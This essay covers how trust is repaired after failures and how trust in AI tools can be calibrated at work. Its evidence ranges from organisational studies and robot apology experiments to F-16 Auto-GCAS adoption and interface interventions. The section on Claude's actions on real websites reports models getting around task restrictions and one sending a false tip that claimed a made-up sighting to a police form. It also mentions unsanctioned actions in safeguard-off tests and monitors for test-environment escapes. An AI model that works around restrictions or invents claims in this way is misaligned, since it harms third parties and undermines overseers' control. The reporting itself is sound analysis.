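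This is one reason why Gillespie and Dietz, in *Trust Repair After an Organization-Level Failure* (2009), reject denial. Their theory is about employees' trust in an employer after something like an accounting fraud or a fatal accident, where the organisation is by definition at least partly responsible. They propose four stages:

1. Immediate response: leaders acknowledge the failure, express regret, announce an investigation and stop any cause they already know about.
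2. Diagnosis: investigators find out what went wrong, including the incentives and procedures that allowed it.
3. Reform: the company fixes what they found, apologises if it was at fault and compensates the people it harmed.
4. Evaluation: it checks whether the reforms worked and makes further changes if they didn't.

A later version for managers, by Dietz and Gillespie, allows 24 to 72 hours for the first stage. They suggest delaying the apology until the investigation is complete, unless the company already knows it was responsible.

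Diagnosing a failure is hard because speed and accuracy conflict. Investigators who rush may blame the wrong people. Early accounts of the 2005 fire at BP's Texas City refinery blamed individual employees, but the official investigation also found management lapses, inadequate maintenance and a lack of training. If the investigation takes too long, rumours spread among employees, and the cause may still be doing damage. An honest diagnosis may also lower trust at first, since employees learn of faults they hadn't known about.

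Reforms also have to be consistent with each other. An ethics course will not convince employees whose managers still reward them for hitting targets by any means. Gillespie and Dietz therefore expect little improvement in trust until different parts of the company send consistent signals, rather than a gradual rise with each reform.

The original paper proposed this theory but did not test it. Gillespie, Dietz and Lockey later used it in *Organizational reintegration and trust repair after an integrity violation* to study a British utility company after a scandal over fraud and manipulated data. The case helps to assess remedies such as open investigations, penance and reform of the whole system, but one company can't show which remedy restored trust, or whether trust would have recovered with time anyway.

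### Restoring trust and reducing distrust

Gillespie and Dietz adopt the model that puts trust and distrust on separate scales, so they argue that the company must address both. It has to reduce the expectation of harm by making further harm difficult, through controls, monitoring and penalties. It also has to give people reasons to rely on it, through good work, openness and care for those affected. They expect good work to be more convincing after a failure of ability, and controls to be more convincing after a failure of integrity or benevolence.

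The prediction follows from the reasoning about lies and mistakes. If Farah's system misread invoices because of poor scanning, 200 correct drafts would be good evidence that the vendor has fixed it. If she thinks the insurer set it to underpay customers, 200 fair drafts might only mean that the insurer is paying fairly while people are watching. She would have more reason to trust the system if someone outside the claims department reviewed every reduced payment.

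Sitkin and Roth, however, had warned that formal rules could make a clash of values worse. The two views may be about different kinds of rule. Gillespie and Dietz stress controls that a company adopts voluntarily, which suggest that it has learned something. When a regulator imposes the same controls, employees may conclude that the company only wants to avoid a fine and will look for ways around the controls. A 2005 study of consumers by Nakayachi and Watabe supports the point about voluntary controls, since monitoring and sanctions that a company introduced voluntarily helped restore its perceived trustworthiness. Guo and colleagues still consider it an open question whether rules and controls are better at reducing distrust or rebuilding trust.

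If Sitkin and Roth are right that trust and distrust have different causes, an apology might restore trust while doing little about distrust. The studies reviewed measured trust after an apology or a denial but did not look separately at distrust.

Compensation has a similar limit. In a 2002 study by Bottom and colleagues, apologies helped, but cooperation did not properly recover until the offender also offered compensation. Desmet and colleagues found in 2011 that paying slightly more than the victim had lost was most effective, but that the amount made no difference when the loss was due to deception. Guo and colleagues knew of no comparable research on whether compensation reduces distrust. They also suspected that replacing the people responsible may restore trust in a few areas without changing how employees see the organisation as a whole.

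### Machines that apologise

Software can also produce apologies and promises, and broken promises affect people's trust in machines. In *Do you still trust me?* (Gibson, Alarcon and colleagues, 2020), 49 students lent money over six rounds to a partner, either a person or a small humanoid robot, who used it to collect boxes in a virtual maze. Each round, the partner promised to return the loan plus half the earnings. The partner kept the promise for three rounds, paid back too little in the next two, and kept it again in the last.

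Averaged over both kinds of partner, trust rose by 0.27 points a round while the partner kept its promises. It fell by 1.06 points after the first broken promise and by another 0.40 after the second. The first broken promise therefore removed about as much trust as four kept ones would have added. The partner offered no apology or explanation, so these figures show how much trust a repair would have to restore. The researchers left the last round out of their statistical model, which couldn't handle a second sudden change, so the model can't show how far renewed good behaviour helped.

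In *Almost Human* (2016), Ewart de Visser and colleagues gave participants advice from a computer, an animated character or a person, and made the advice gradually less reliable. Trust fell less when the adviser was more humanlike. When the researchers added humanlike attempts to repair trust, these differences largely disappeared. An ordinary program that apologises may therefore keep trust it would otherwise lose, even though its advice is no better.

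Trust repair has limits when failures continue. In *Three Strikes and You Are Out!* (2023), Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert had people work with a robot that made repeated mistakes and responded with an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise. None of the four fully restored how trustworthy the robot seemed. Apologies, explanations and promises ended up working about equally well, while denials were consistently the least effective. This agrees with the experiments on people, since the robot's mistakes were failures of ability. Repeated mistakes also give people a good reason to discount an apology, because the earlier one wasn't followed by better performance.

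### When repair makes trust worse

If words can restore trust in a machine, they can also restore trust that its performance doesn't justify. Suppose the system that drafts Farah's decisions is right 85% of the time. One absurd draft lowers the accuracy she expects by 8 percentage points, and a polite apology on the screen raises it by 6.

| What Farah expected at first | After the error | After the apology | Distance from the truth, before and after the apology |
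|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 77 | 83 | 8 points too low, then 2 too low |
| 95 | 87 | 93 | 2 points too high, then 8 too high |

In the first case, she had lost too much trust over one bad draft, and the apology moves her back towards the right level. In the second, the error had removed nearly all of her excess trust, and the apology restores most of it. An experiment that counted any rise in trust as a success would count both cases as successes.

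There is less reason to trust an apology from a language model than one from a colleague. A colleague who apologises can take more care next time, so listeners give the apology some weight. A language model can write an equally convincing apology without changing. Unless somebody retrains it, corrects its instructions or gives it a record of the mistake, it is just as likely to make the same mistake in the next conversation. A promise to do better is no more reliable, because the model may have no way to keep it.

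An explanation can be more useful than an apology, provided it is true. If the system says "The scan cut off the last column, so I misread the total," Farah knows which drafts to check. She could not work that out from "I'm sorry, I'll be more careful." But the explanation may itself be wrong, so she may need to look at the scan. Denial is also appropriate when the system is not at fault. If Farah blames it for an error that was in the customer's own form, correcting her restores trust that it lost unfairly.

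### Claude's actions on real websites

In October 2026, Anthropic faced problems of trust in both its Claude models and its own supervision of them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), most were forms of what the company calls "persistence", meaning that when Claude could not complete a task as given, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case, on 18 July, a model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The site marked the tip as spam and did not forward it to the police. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact.

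The false tip could be a failure of either kind. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's job was to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. Its instructions prohibited logging in and making purchases, among other things, but not submitting forms. On this reading, the model broke no explicit rule and failed to recognise that a police form was unsuitable for practice. But it also falsely claimed to remember seeing someone in the area. The headline of Landymore's *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (2026) describes the model as posing as a person who might have information. Anyone who judges the model as they would a human witness will call the claimed sighting a lie, even if its instructions allowed it to submit forms.

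The workarounds are harder to blame on incompetence, because getting past a restriction takes some skill. A more capable model might do it more often. Observers who blame a lack of ability will expect the next model to behave better simply because it is more capable. It makes more sense to treat the workarounds as breaches of rules, which call for different training and firmer limits.

A lie from a model doesn't necessarily justify the conclusion about character that observers would draw about a dishonest accountant. One lie is damning only if we assume honest people never lie, and a model's behaviour can vary between runs of the same task. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a separate case in which the UK's AI Security Institute tested a model with some of its usual safeguards switched off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned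 actions that affected real people and organisations. A developer can present a model with the same temptation 43 times and count how often it misbehaves, which no employer can do with an accountant. Good behaviour is then much better evidence about a model than about a person, as long as the tests resemble real use and the model does not behave differently because it is being tested.

The police also complained about the company. They learned of the tip on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it, and called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The length of the delay doesn't show whether Anthropic's monitoring was too weak to catch the tip sooner, which would be a failure of competence, or whether the company noticed it much earlier and waited, which would be a failure of integrity.

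Judged against the four stages, the response was strongest on stopping the known cause. Anthropic notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House. It also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, a voluntary control of the kind Gillespie and Dietz recommend after a breach of integrity. This control does not cover customers' agents, which may still use the web, so customers depend more on the changes the company said it was making to Claude's training.

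The diagnosis is harder to assess from outside because Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations. It had sound reasons, since the organisations had asked it to and naming them could have exposed weaknesses in their systems. A quick investigation can also miss incidents. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), when the company investigated more serious incidents earlier in the year, it first searched about 141,000 transcripts by a quick method because it wanted to disclose incidents soon. The search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, and the company then widened it to about 481 million transcripts.

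Some reforms were already in place by October. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a system that detects when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access. The system blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. The October cases called for further safeguards, because a tool built to catch escapes might well miss a model that has permission to use the web and fills in the wrong form.

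For the evaluation stage, Anthropic is keeping live access off until it confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these", as Bot Mutiny quotes it. This is a clearer test than a promise to do better, but Anthropic itself decides whether it has passed. In the British case, an independent report appeared alongside Anthropic's own assessment. A similar outside check on the monitoring would give sceptics more reason to believe the result.

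The October report followed disclosures in July and September, and Gillespie and Dietz expect repair to be much harder after repeated failures. But a company that searches 481 million transcripts will find more to disclose than one that doesn't look, so customers who judge developers by their number of disclosures will favour those that search least. Silence did badly in the experiments by Ferrin and colleagues because the audience had already heard the accusation. A company may lose no trust by staying silent about a failure that nobody outside it knows about. The Philadelphia police, for example, knew nothing about the tip until Anthropic told them.

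## How employers and colleagues shape trust in AI

Anthropic itself told the Philadelphia police about the false tip, but most people who work with AI seldom hear directly from a developer. They hear about a system from managers and colleagues, often before they can try it. Their opinions of those people and of the employer's reasons for buying the system affect how they judge it.

### Trust before first use

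Suppose Farah has not yet seen a draft from the claims system. She knows the vendor's name. A colleague in another office says the system once underpaid a customer by £8,000, while her team leader, who handled claims for years, thinks the system is good. Their views give her some basis for judging it, since both have seen more of it than she has.

It is easy to count the same failure more than once when several people talk about it, though. If ten colleagues mention the £8,000 mistake, Farah has still heard of only one mistake. In Guo and Yang's tally model, with their illustrative weights, one failure lowers a new user's trust from 0.50 to 0.33. If she counted each retelling as a separate failure, her trust would fall to 0.08. People also prefer to retell dramatic events, so she will hear little about the thousands of drafts that were fine.

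Trust in a new technology can depend on who presents it. Koltai, Ho and colleagues interviewed US Air Force test pilots for *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*. The pilots said they were more likely to trust a new technology if a fellow pilot presented it than if a manager or an engineer did. That preference is reasonable, because another pilot knows the job and will be in the cockpit if the technology fails.

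An organisation can also signal that a system is trustworthy without anyone praising it. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, argue that a machine's outputs can gain authority from delegation and organisational rules. If Farah has to give a written reason for changing a system's draft but not for approving it, her employer is treating the draft as right by default. She may reasonably assume that somebody checked whether that was justified, even if nobody did.

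Information about a partner can influence people more than the partner's behaviour. Yasseri and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, in which people played a repeated game with either a human or a bot and were told, truthfully or falsely, which it was. The bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but they lost this advantage when players were told they were bots. Because the researchers varied this information separately from the partner's behaviour, the information itself must have made the difference.

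### The tool, the supervisor, the employer and the developer

When Farah uses the claims system, she depends on several parties, and she has different evidence about each.

| Party | What Farah depends on it for | What she can judge it by |
|---|---|---|
| The system | Correct drafts | Drafts she has checked, and colleagues' reports |
| Her supervisor | Fair treatment when she changes a draft or misses an error | How the supervisor has treated her and others |
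| The insurer | Fair use of the system and of the data it records about her | Earlier reorganisations and job cuts, and whether announcements proved true |
| The vendor | Sound design and prompt repairs | Its reputation, and how it handled earlier faults |

She may trust the vendor to build accurate software but expect the insurer to use it against her. A single question about whether she "trusts the AI" would mix these two judgments.

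Kramer and Cook's *Trust and Distrust in Organizations* summarises a survey of social workers and their supervisors by John Brehm and Scott Gates. Social workers' trust in their supervisors depended largely on whether supervisors had opportunities to work with them and train them. Social workers were also much more likely to trust a supervisor who they felt protected them from outside interference. Those who trusted their supervisor put in more effort and felt freer to use their own judgement.

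Trust in a leader can also depend on what people think of the organisation. Kurt Dirks and Daniel Skarlicki studied employees in the financial services department of a large bank. Employees who thought their leader had integrity did more than their job required, but only if they also considered the leader and the organisation benevolent. If the same holds for new technology, an honest manager's praise for an AI system may do little to persuade staff who think the company doesn't care about them.

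### Paper mills in the 1980s

Shoshana Zuboff's *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988) describes her study of three paper mills where workers now ran the machinery through computers. Operators who used to walk the mill floor sat in a control room. At the mill she calls Piney Wood, they watched coloured numbers and graphics on screens.

Many of the pulp workers didn't know whether to believe the screens. *I wouldn’t bank on IT*, a review of Zuboff's book, describes a "crisis of trust" in which workers wondered what the symbols really meant and what "mashing a button" really did. Someone who looks into a tank can see whether it is full, but a screen may show a full tank because a sensor is stuck.

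*Computer transformations in the world of workers*, in The Christian Science Monitor, describes some workers who depended on a computer they distrusted and others who relied on it completely. Office workers could sometimes protect themselves. For example, Zuboff (1981), in *Psychological and Organizational Implications of Computer-Mediated Work*, describes a bank analyst who distrusted the system and kept parallel records, which meant doing part of the work twice.

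In Lee and See's summary, mill operators came to accept the new controls through trial and error, then an understanding of the technology, and finally a leap of faith. The mills helped somewhat with the first two steps. Operators watched the floors they used to walk on closed-circuit television, so they could press a button and see whether anything happened. They also learned to picture the plant from the display. One engineer explained that a dash on the screen should bring to mind a room 25 feet square and 24 feet high, full of pulp. The leap of faith presumably came when an operator acted on the dash without looking at the television, even in conditions nobody had tried.

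Operators also had more reason to learn the system when it gave them something useful. At a mill that Zuboff calls Tiger Creek, production workers could at first see the same cost and price information as their managers, and used it to make very profitable changes.

Zuboff relied on interviews and observation, which can show how operators reached acceptance, but not how many did or whether their faith in the controls was justified. According to the review, her evidence for some of her conclusions is highly contradictory.

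### A jet that takes control from its pilot

The US Air Force provides a better record of how trust changed after a system entered service. The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto-GCAS, takes over when the jet is about to hit the ground, rolls the wings level and pulls up hard. Its designers intended it for pilots who have lost consciousness, become disoriented or have too much to do. *How Automation Distrust Leads to Pilot Deaths* (Brill, Rupert and Swanberg, 2017) dates the system's development to at least 1983 and describes "fierce resistance" from pilots.

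Koltai and colleagues used questionnaires, one-hour interviews, and observation at work and at social events to study 15 test pilots who had flown with the system before it entered service. Some people in the Air Force believed that crashing a working aircraft into the ground "weeds out the weak", and that good pilots therefore didn't need the system. Several test pilots said the system would help their colleagues but did not mention their own safety. Like the pump operators in Lee's experiments, they compared the machine with themselves.

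Pilots particularly disliked the idea of a system that pulled up when they didn't need it to. To prevent this, test pilots flew towards the ground and rated the remaining time by how anxious they felt. The developers used these flights to set the system to act when 1.5 seconds remained, and pilots said they would have pulled up by then themselves. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (2016) also links test pilots' trust to the system not activating unnecessarily and manoeuvring much as a pilot would.

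Reputation both raised and lowered trust in Auto-GCAS. Test pilots said that respect for the engineers and managers had raised their trust in the system before they ever flew with it. But there was also gossip that it didn't work, although none of the aircraft that had crashed carried it. Some pilots believed they had flown with Auto-GCAS when they had flown with a different system, perhaps because several systems had similar names.

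Eleven of the test pilots marked on a graph how their trust compared with the system's capability, both at first and at the time of the study. They tended to trust it too little at first, and only slightly too little by the end. This is a rare attempt to measure calibration outside a laboratory, but it relies on the pilots' own retrospective judgements of both trust and capability. The pilots had also helped to develop the system, which may have biased them in its favour. Koltai and colleagues say that their data can't establish causes.

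### What changed operational pilots' minds

The Air Force put Auto-GCAS into its F-16 fleet in September 2014, and researchers then tracked ordinary pilots' views of it. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reports the first year's interviews, and *Trust Research in AFRL* (Lyons, 2021) summarises all three years. The activation rate in the table appears to be the share of pilots who had experienced an activation.

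| Year of study | Surveyed | Interviewed | Trust, as Lyons describes it | Activation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 142 | 168 | Highly variable, moderate at best | About 10% |
| 2 | 100 | 131 | Moderate to high | About 20% |
| 3 | 77 | 103 | Very high and universal | About 34% |

In the first year, pilots knew little about the system, and early errors had made them unsure of it. Some units flew with it switched off. Technical explanations of the causes of the errors helped build trust, as did the good reputation of the people who had tested the system. Two arrowheads on the pilot's display, called chevrons, also helped by making the system's behaviour more predictable. They move towards each other and meet as the system pulls the aircraft up.

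Stories spread among the pilots from the start. The first reported save, of an F-16 in Syria, made the news in February 2015. Then the system rescued a trainee from an allied country who had passed out under high g-forces. *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) describes a published video of the fourth confirmed save, probably the same incident, which showed the view through the unconscious pilot's display. Lyons calls the video of the trainee's rescue the tipping point and says it became "kind of legendary". According to Edwards AFB, a California air base, the trainee and his instructor later visited the squadron that had tested the system there, and they met in an auditorium named after a pilot who died in 2001 when he flew a jet without Auto-GCAS into the ground.

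The video gave pilots evidence they could hardly get otherwise. Most will never need the system, so they can't build up a record of successes as Farah can with her drafts. But rescues alone don't show how reliable the system is, because pilots would hear the same four stories whether it had worked in four emergencies out of four or four out of 40.

The study can't separate the effect of the stories from everything else that changed. Instructors began to have pilots trigger a similar recovery themselves, so they got to know the manoeuvre, and more pilots experienced a real activation. In the second year, pilots complained about a new kind of unnecessary activation, and by the third a fix was coming. The researchers passed their results to the engineers, who improved the system, so pilots in the third year were judging a better system. The researchers were also not neutral about the outcome.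 Lachance (2015) wrote in *AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems* that they hoped to see more articles like the one about Syria as they worked to improve trust. The number of pilots surveyed also fell by almost half, and sceptics may have been less inclined to take part.

Trust can be "very high and universal" without being well calibrated. Three of the 15 test pilots had expected Auto-GCAS to change how people fly, and one said he was more comfortable flying lower with it. Some worried that pilots would use the chevrons to judge how close to the ground they could go. By the third year, pilots were using them when strafing (diving to fire at targets on the ground). This may be a sensible use of good information or the misuse that test pilots feared, and we can't tell which from a trust survey.

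Researchers can also blame distrust too readily. In 2015, a Black Hawk helicopter crash killed 11 people after the crew set up the automatic hover but engaged it far too late. Brill and colleagues attribute the deaths to distrust, but the crew had lost their bearings in fog at night, so they may have trusted the automation and not realised in time that they needed it.

### Good systems with unwelcome purposes

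Auto-GCAS is meant to save the life of the person who has to trust it, an advantage few workplace systems share. Employers usually buy AI for their own reasons, and a system that works well for the employer may harm the people who use it. If Farah expects the insurer to replace her team once the drafts are good enough, each correct draft gives her more reason to trust the system's work but also to distrust its purpose.

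Monitoring can have the same effect. *What Have we Learned from the Smart Machine?*, by Burton-Jones, explains Zuboff's distinction between information technology's power to *automate* work and its power to *informate*, or record data about the work people do through it. Employees often can't have one without the other. At a commercial printer, for instance, a system meant to manage production and invoice customers also recorded what machine operators were doing from moment to moment.

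Farah's system likewise records which drafts she changes and how long she takes. The insurer could use these records to find the system's weak points or to rank its staff. If she suspects it is ranking staff, she may stop correcting doubtful drafts, and the insurer will lose its best information on where the system fails. Zuboff described a similar vicious circle in which managers limit their staff's discretion and staff withdraw because they feel they have none. She also imagined a workplace where managers used technology for surveillance and employees responded with new ways to protect themselves and even sabotage.

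Kramer and Cook summarise the political scientist Gary Miller's explanation of why monitoring can backfire. Supervisors and workers often have an unspoken bargain in which supervisors watch less closely and workers try harder than they must. The bargain holds because supervisors could start watching closely again and workers could do only the minimum. Supervisors benefit partly because watching people is expensive. Software that records everything makes it cheap, so AI could weaken supervisors' reason to keep the bargain even if employers bought the AI for another purpose.

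Targets can make people rely on a system they don't trust. Suppose the insurer assumes that the drafts save time and raises Farah's target from 20 claims a day to 60 without asking her team. In a seven-hour day, her time for each claim falls from 21 minutes to seven. If it takes her 12 minutes to read a file properly, she will have to approve many drafts unread. She would appear from the usage figures to trust the system, but she may have concluded that the insurer doesn't care whether the drafts are right.

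### What employees think of their employers

Surveys suggest that many employees have doubts of this kind. The communications firm Edelman (2026) reported that 74% of employees worldwide trusted their employer, down five points since August 2024 and the first fall since 2021. Some 77% worried about losing their jobs because of factors such as automation, offshoring, tariffs or a lack of training. That question covers much more than AI, but AI integration was the most common major change employees had experienced in the past year.

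Senior and junior staff had very different views. Edelman defines executives as staff from executive director up to chief executive, and associates as staff below manager.

| | Executives | Associates |
|---|---|---|
| Say management always tells employees the truth | 79% | 46% |
| Say management communicates regularly about the organisation | 78% | 55% |
| Say their overall experience of recent changes was not positive | 17% | 49% |

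The figures on change cover only people who had experienced at least one change. The gap on truthfulness exists partly because executives are management and were in effect rating themselves. "Always" is also a strict standard, since a junior employee who remembers one misleading announcement should answer no. Even so, executives planning an AI project would be unwise to assume that staff will believe what they say about its purpose.

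Edelman doesn't give a sample size alongside its ten main findings, so it is hard to tell how precise the figures are. Edelman also sells advice on communication, and several of its findings favour more communication. The question about trusting one's employer doesn't specify what employees trust their employer to do. Someone may trust their employer to pay them on time and still expect to lose their job to software.

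The survey also found that 82% of people with a positive overall experience of change trusted their chief executive, compared with 49% of those with a negative one. Several explanations fit these figures equally well. Trusted leaders may make change easier, a badly run project may have destroyed trust in the person who ordered it, or a company in trouble may have both unpopular leaders and painful changes. The study by Brehm and Gates has a similar limit, because social workers who try harder may also earn more support from their supervisors.

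The quasi-experiment by Mayer and Davis is better evidence about cause, but it showed that a more acceptable appraisal system raised trust in management, not that trust made staff accept the system. To test whether trust in management makes staff accept AI, an employer could give similar offices the same tool and choose at random which of them hear about it from a manager they trust. Without such a test, it is safest to conclude only that people who trust their leaders also tend to have better experiences of change, and that each may contribute to the other.

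### Choosing AI over people

Low trust in people can make employees avoid AI, but it may also lead them to prefer it. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, gave 55 Colombian students 30 everyday problems, such as finding out when the light bulb was invented or deciding what to do about a wish for revenge. For each problem, the students chose whether to ask an AI chatbot, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult or a priest. They chose adults 35% of the time, chatbots 28% and peers 25%. In one group of nine problems, mostly factual, they chose chatbots 74% of the time.

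In a statistical model of three of the problems where the chatbot was popular, students who trusted priests, peers and adults less were more likely to choose it. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas call this *deferred trust*, meaning that distrust of people leads someone to rely on AI instead.

The evidence for this is weak. One measure of such a model is how often it ranks a student who chose the chatbot above one who did not. Guessing would score 0.50, and the model scored between 0.54 and 0.63. The researchers emphasise average precision, on which the model scored 0.86 to 0.88, but that measure is high whenever most people make the same choice. If 80% of students had chosen the chatbot, a random ranking would have scored about 0.80.

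The title also claims more than a choice between helpers can show. Someone who has to choose one of five helpers and distrusts three is more likely to choose one of the other two, even if they trust neither very much. On average, these students rated their trust in AI at 3.2, lower than their trust in peers (3.6) or adults (3.7). The study therefore fits the simpler idea that people compare AI with whatever else is available.

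In Edelman's survey, 35% of employees said AI was better than their manager at solving difficult problems, while 18% said their manager was better. Some of the 35% presumably find AI more capable or easier to reach. Others may be like Mayer and colleagues' hypothetical employee, who won't tell her mentor about a serious mistake in case he uses it against her. She could ask a chatbot instead, but that may be no safer if her employer can read the conversation.

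### When AI corrects an expert

An employee who works with AI also has to consider what other people will think of her. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) had 157 people play a student planning courses with an adviser. Everything went smoothly for some participants, while for others the adviser missed an invalid course choice. The adviser then found the mistake by checking a rule book, asked an AI assistant to check the plan, or was corrected by an AI assistant that stepped in automatically. Every participant ended up with a correct schedule.

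Participants who saw a mistake trusted the adviser less and were less willing to use them again. They also rated the adviser lower on integrity and benevolence, even though missing an invalid course is a failure of ability. Participants trusted the AI about as much when it had caught a mistake as when there had been none to catch. It made no significant difference whether the AI stepped in automatically or the adviser called on it.

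The AI in this experiment never made an error, so people had little reason to distrust it in any version. Trust in the adviser fell least when the AI stepped in automatically. However, the differences were small enough to be due to chance, and the study could have missed a modest effect. Participants dealt with the adviser only once, in a session that took about 17 minutes including the questionnaire. Someone who had known an adviser for years might forgive a mistake more easily.

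If the result holds in real jobs, professionals have a reason to resist AI that visibly checks their work, even when they know it is accurate. When the system catches Farah's mistake in front of a customer, the customer gets the right payment but trusts her less. She might reasonably prefer the system to correct her before the customer sees the mistake.

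## What an organisation can do to match trust to the system

Farah's employer decides whether the system corrects her in private or in front of a customer, and it can make many similar choices. Some of these measures change what staff know about a system or how they reach a decision, which may bring their trust closer to what the system can do. Others limit the system so that misplaced trust does less harm. The evidence on each measure is uneven, and several changed either what people thought or what they did, but not both.

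| Measure | Effect on what people think | Effect on what people do |
|---|---|---|
| Telling users a model's limits | Small, and only on ratings of single outputs | Not measured |
| Showing uncertainty | No clear change in trust in the AI | More agreement or less outside checking, depending on the format |
| Explanations | Can raise trust in wrong outputs too | Less overreliance if they make checking easier |
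| Deciding before seeing the advice | Often frustrates people | Usually less overreliance |
| Training that includes failures | Examples of weak outputs made no difference | More checking in one small experiment |
| Widening an agent's tasks in stages | Largely untested | Largely untested |

### Telling people what a system gets wrong

The cheapest measure is to tell staff where a system fails. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 418 adults in the UK, who each saw an AI system's assessments of 15 images of skin lesions. For each image, participants saw a score for how likely melanoma was, a score for how reliable the assessment was, and a map of the areas that had influenced it. They rated their trust in each assessment and estimated its accuracy.

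Before the participants began, one group saw no examples. Three other groups saw two examples each. The AI was confident in both examples for one group, unconfident in both for another, and confident in only one for the third. A fifth group saw one example of each kind and also learned that slightly rotating or blurring an image could change the result a great deal.

The warning had little effect. On some measures, the fifth group's ratings of single assessments were calibrated differently from those of the group with no examples, but its overall trust in the system was not. The fairest comparison is with the group that saw the same mix of examples without the warning, and the difference between those two groups was not significant. Whether people had seen confident or unconfident examples also made no difference.

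Calibration did not visibly improve over the 15 images either, which is not very surprising because participants never learned which assessments were correct. The result is therefore weak evidence about employees who do find out.

Ventura and colleagues emphasise that the particular set of images people saw mattered much more than the introduction. The set accounted for about 31% of the variation in the gap between trust ratings and the AI's actual performance, but only 6% of the variation in the ratings themselves. Much of the 31% may arise simply because the AI's accuracy differed between sets. If everyone gave a rating of 70 whatever they saw, they would be 15 points out when the AI got 55% of a set right and 5 points out when it got 75% right. Calibration would then differ between sets even if nobody had noticed a difference in the AI's performance.

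The study measured judgements, so it can't show whether a warning changes what people do. Employers can't assume that adding a page on limitations to the training material will make staff check more.

### Showing how sure the system is

An uncertainty score can show which outputs need attention, whereas a warning applies equally to all of them. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared three ways of showing uncertainty. The study gave 192 American graduates eight hard medical questions, each with an answer from a language model. Half the answers were wrong. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other three groups also saw one type of uncertainty display, which was a single score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the argument, or red shading on the most uncertain words. Everyone could follow links or search the web before deciding.

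| | No uncertainty shown | Whole answer | Each step | Each word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67% | 66% | 67% | 73% |
| Final answer correct | 66% | 62% | 65% | 65% |

Shading the words made people agree with the AI more, and there was no sign that this happened only when the AI was right. One possible reason is that the shading shows how uncertain the model was about each word, not whether the claim is true, so a false sentence in fluent medical language may have hardly any red in it.

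Showing scores for each step did not change how much people agreed with the AI, but it made them check less. They clicked on links for 32% of questions, compared with 56% without scores, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. They were also less confident in their own answers. Their stated trust in the AI did not differ significantly from the other groups', so a trust survey would not have detected the change.

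It is unclear whether less checking was harmful, since accuracy stayed about the same. People with scores for each step searched more often when the AI was wrong than when it was right, so the scores may have helped them choose what to check. Alternatively, the questions may have been too hard for checking to help much. One participant who felt very confident and reported verifying answers carefully got half of them right. An employer would need to test a display on its own staff and count the errors they catch, because a display that looks more informative can make people less careful.

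### Explanations that make checking easier

According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), explanations can also lead people to accept more recommendations, even when those are wrong. In five earlier studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone.

Designers can aim for explanations that make the system's decisions easy to check. Suppose the claims system refuses a claim and writes, "The policy excludes gradual leaks." To check this, Farah would have to find the clause and work out when the leak began. If the system highlights the clause and the line in the plumber's report that dates the leak, she can check both in half a minute. The highlighted version may not be any more persuasive, but it makes a wrong refusal much easier to catch.

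### Deciding before seeing the advice

Before she sees the draft, Farah could also decide what she would pay. If she expects to pay £1,400 and the draft gives £900, she has a reason to check a figure that might otherwise have seemed plausible. Researchers call this kind of intervention *cognitive forcing* because it interrupts automatic acceptance and makes people think. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea came from fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose.

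Forcing has the best record of changing behaviour, at least in short experiments. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues found that it reduced overreliance on average. But people tended to find the most effective versions the most frustrating, and the benefit was greatest for people who enjoy effortful thinking. *AI Watchdog* describes a study in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and three kinds of forcing failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations.

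The prompt may work less well after months of use. De Jong points out that people may learn to answer it without thinking, as they do with repeated warnings. Answering it also takes time, so staff with high targets will want to skip it, and a firm may prefer a rival product without it.

An employer could limit both problems by using forcing on a random sample. If Farah handles 60 claims a day and decides one in 20 before seeing the draft, she decides three alone, which takes 36 minutes at 12 minutes each. The insurer could later compare her decisions and the system's with the correct result. That would show how often each is right, which would help her calibrate both her self-confidence and her trust in the system.

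### Training with failures, and widening an agent's work

Staff who have only seen a system succeed have had no practice in catching its errors. In a 2008 experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 24 people used an automated aid to diagnose faults in a simulated plant. Those who had been given wrong diagnoses in training checked the aid's advice more thoroughly than those who had only been told that it could fail, though many still checked too little. But in the study of skin lesions, seeing examples of unconfident assessments made no difference. People may learn more from dealing with a failure than from looking at one, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

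Haritz and colleagues suggest that training should help people put errors in context, so that one failure doesn't make them reject a useful system. In their approach, students use a working model, then modify it, then build their own. They propose this for teaching machine learning in general and have not tested its effect on trust. An office could try a simpler version by planting known errors in practice files and showing people afterwards which ones they missed.

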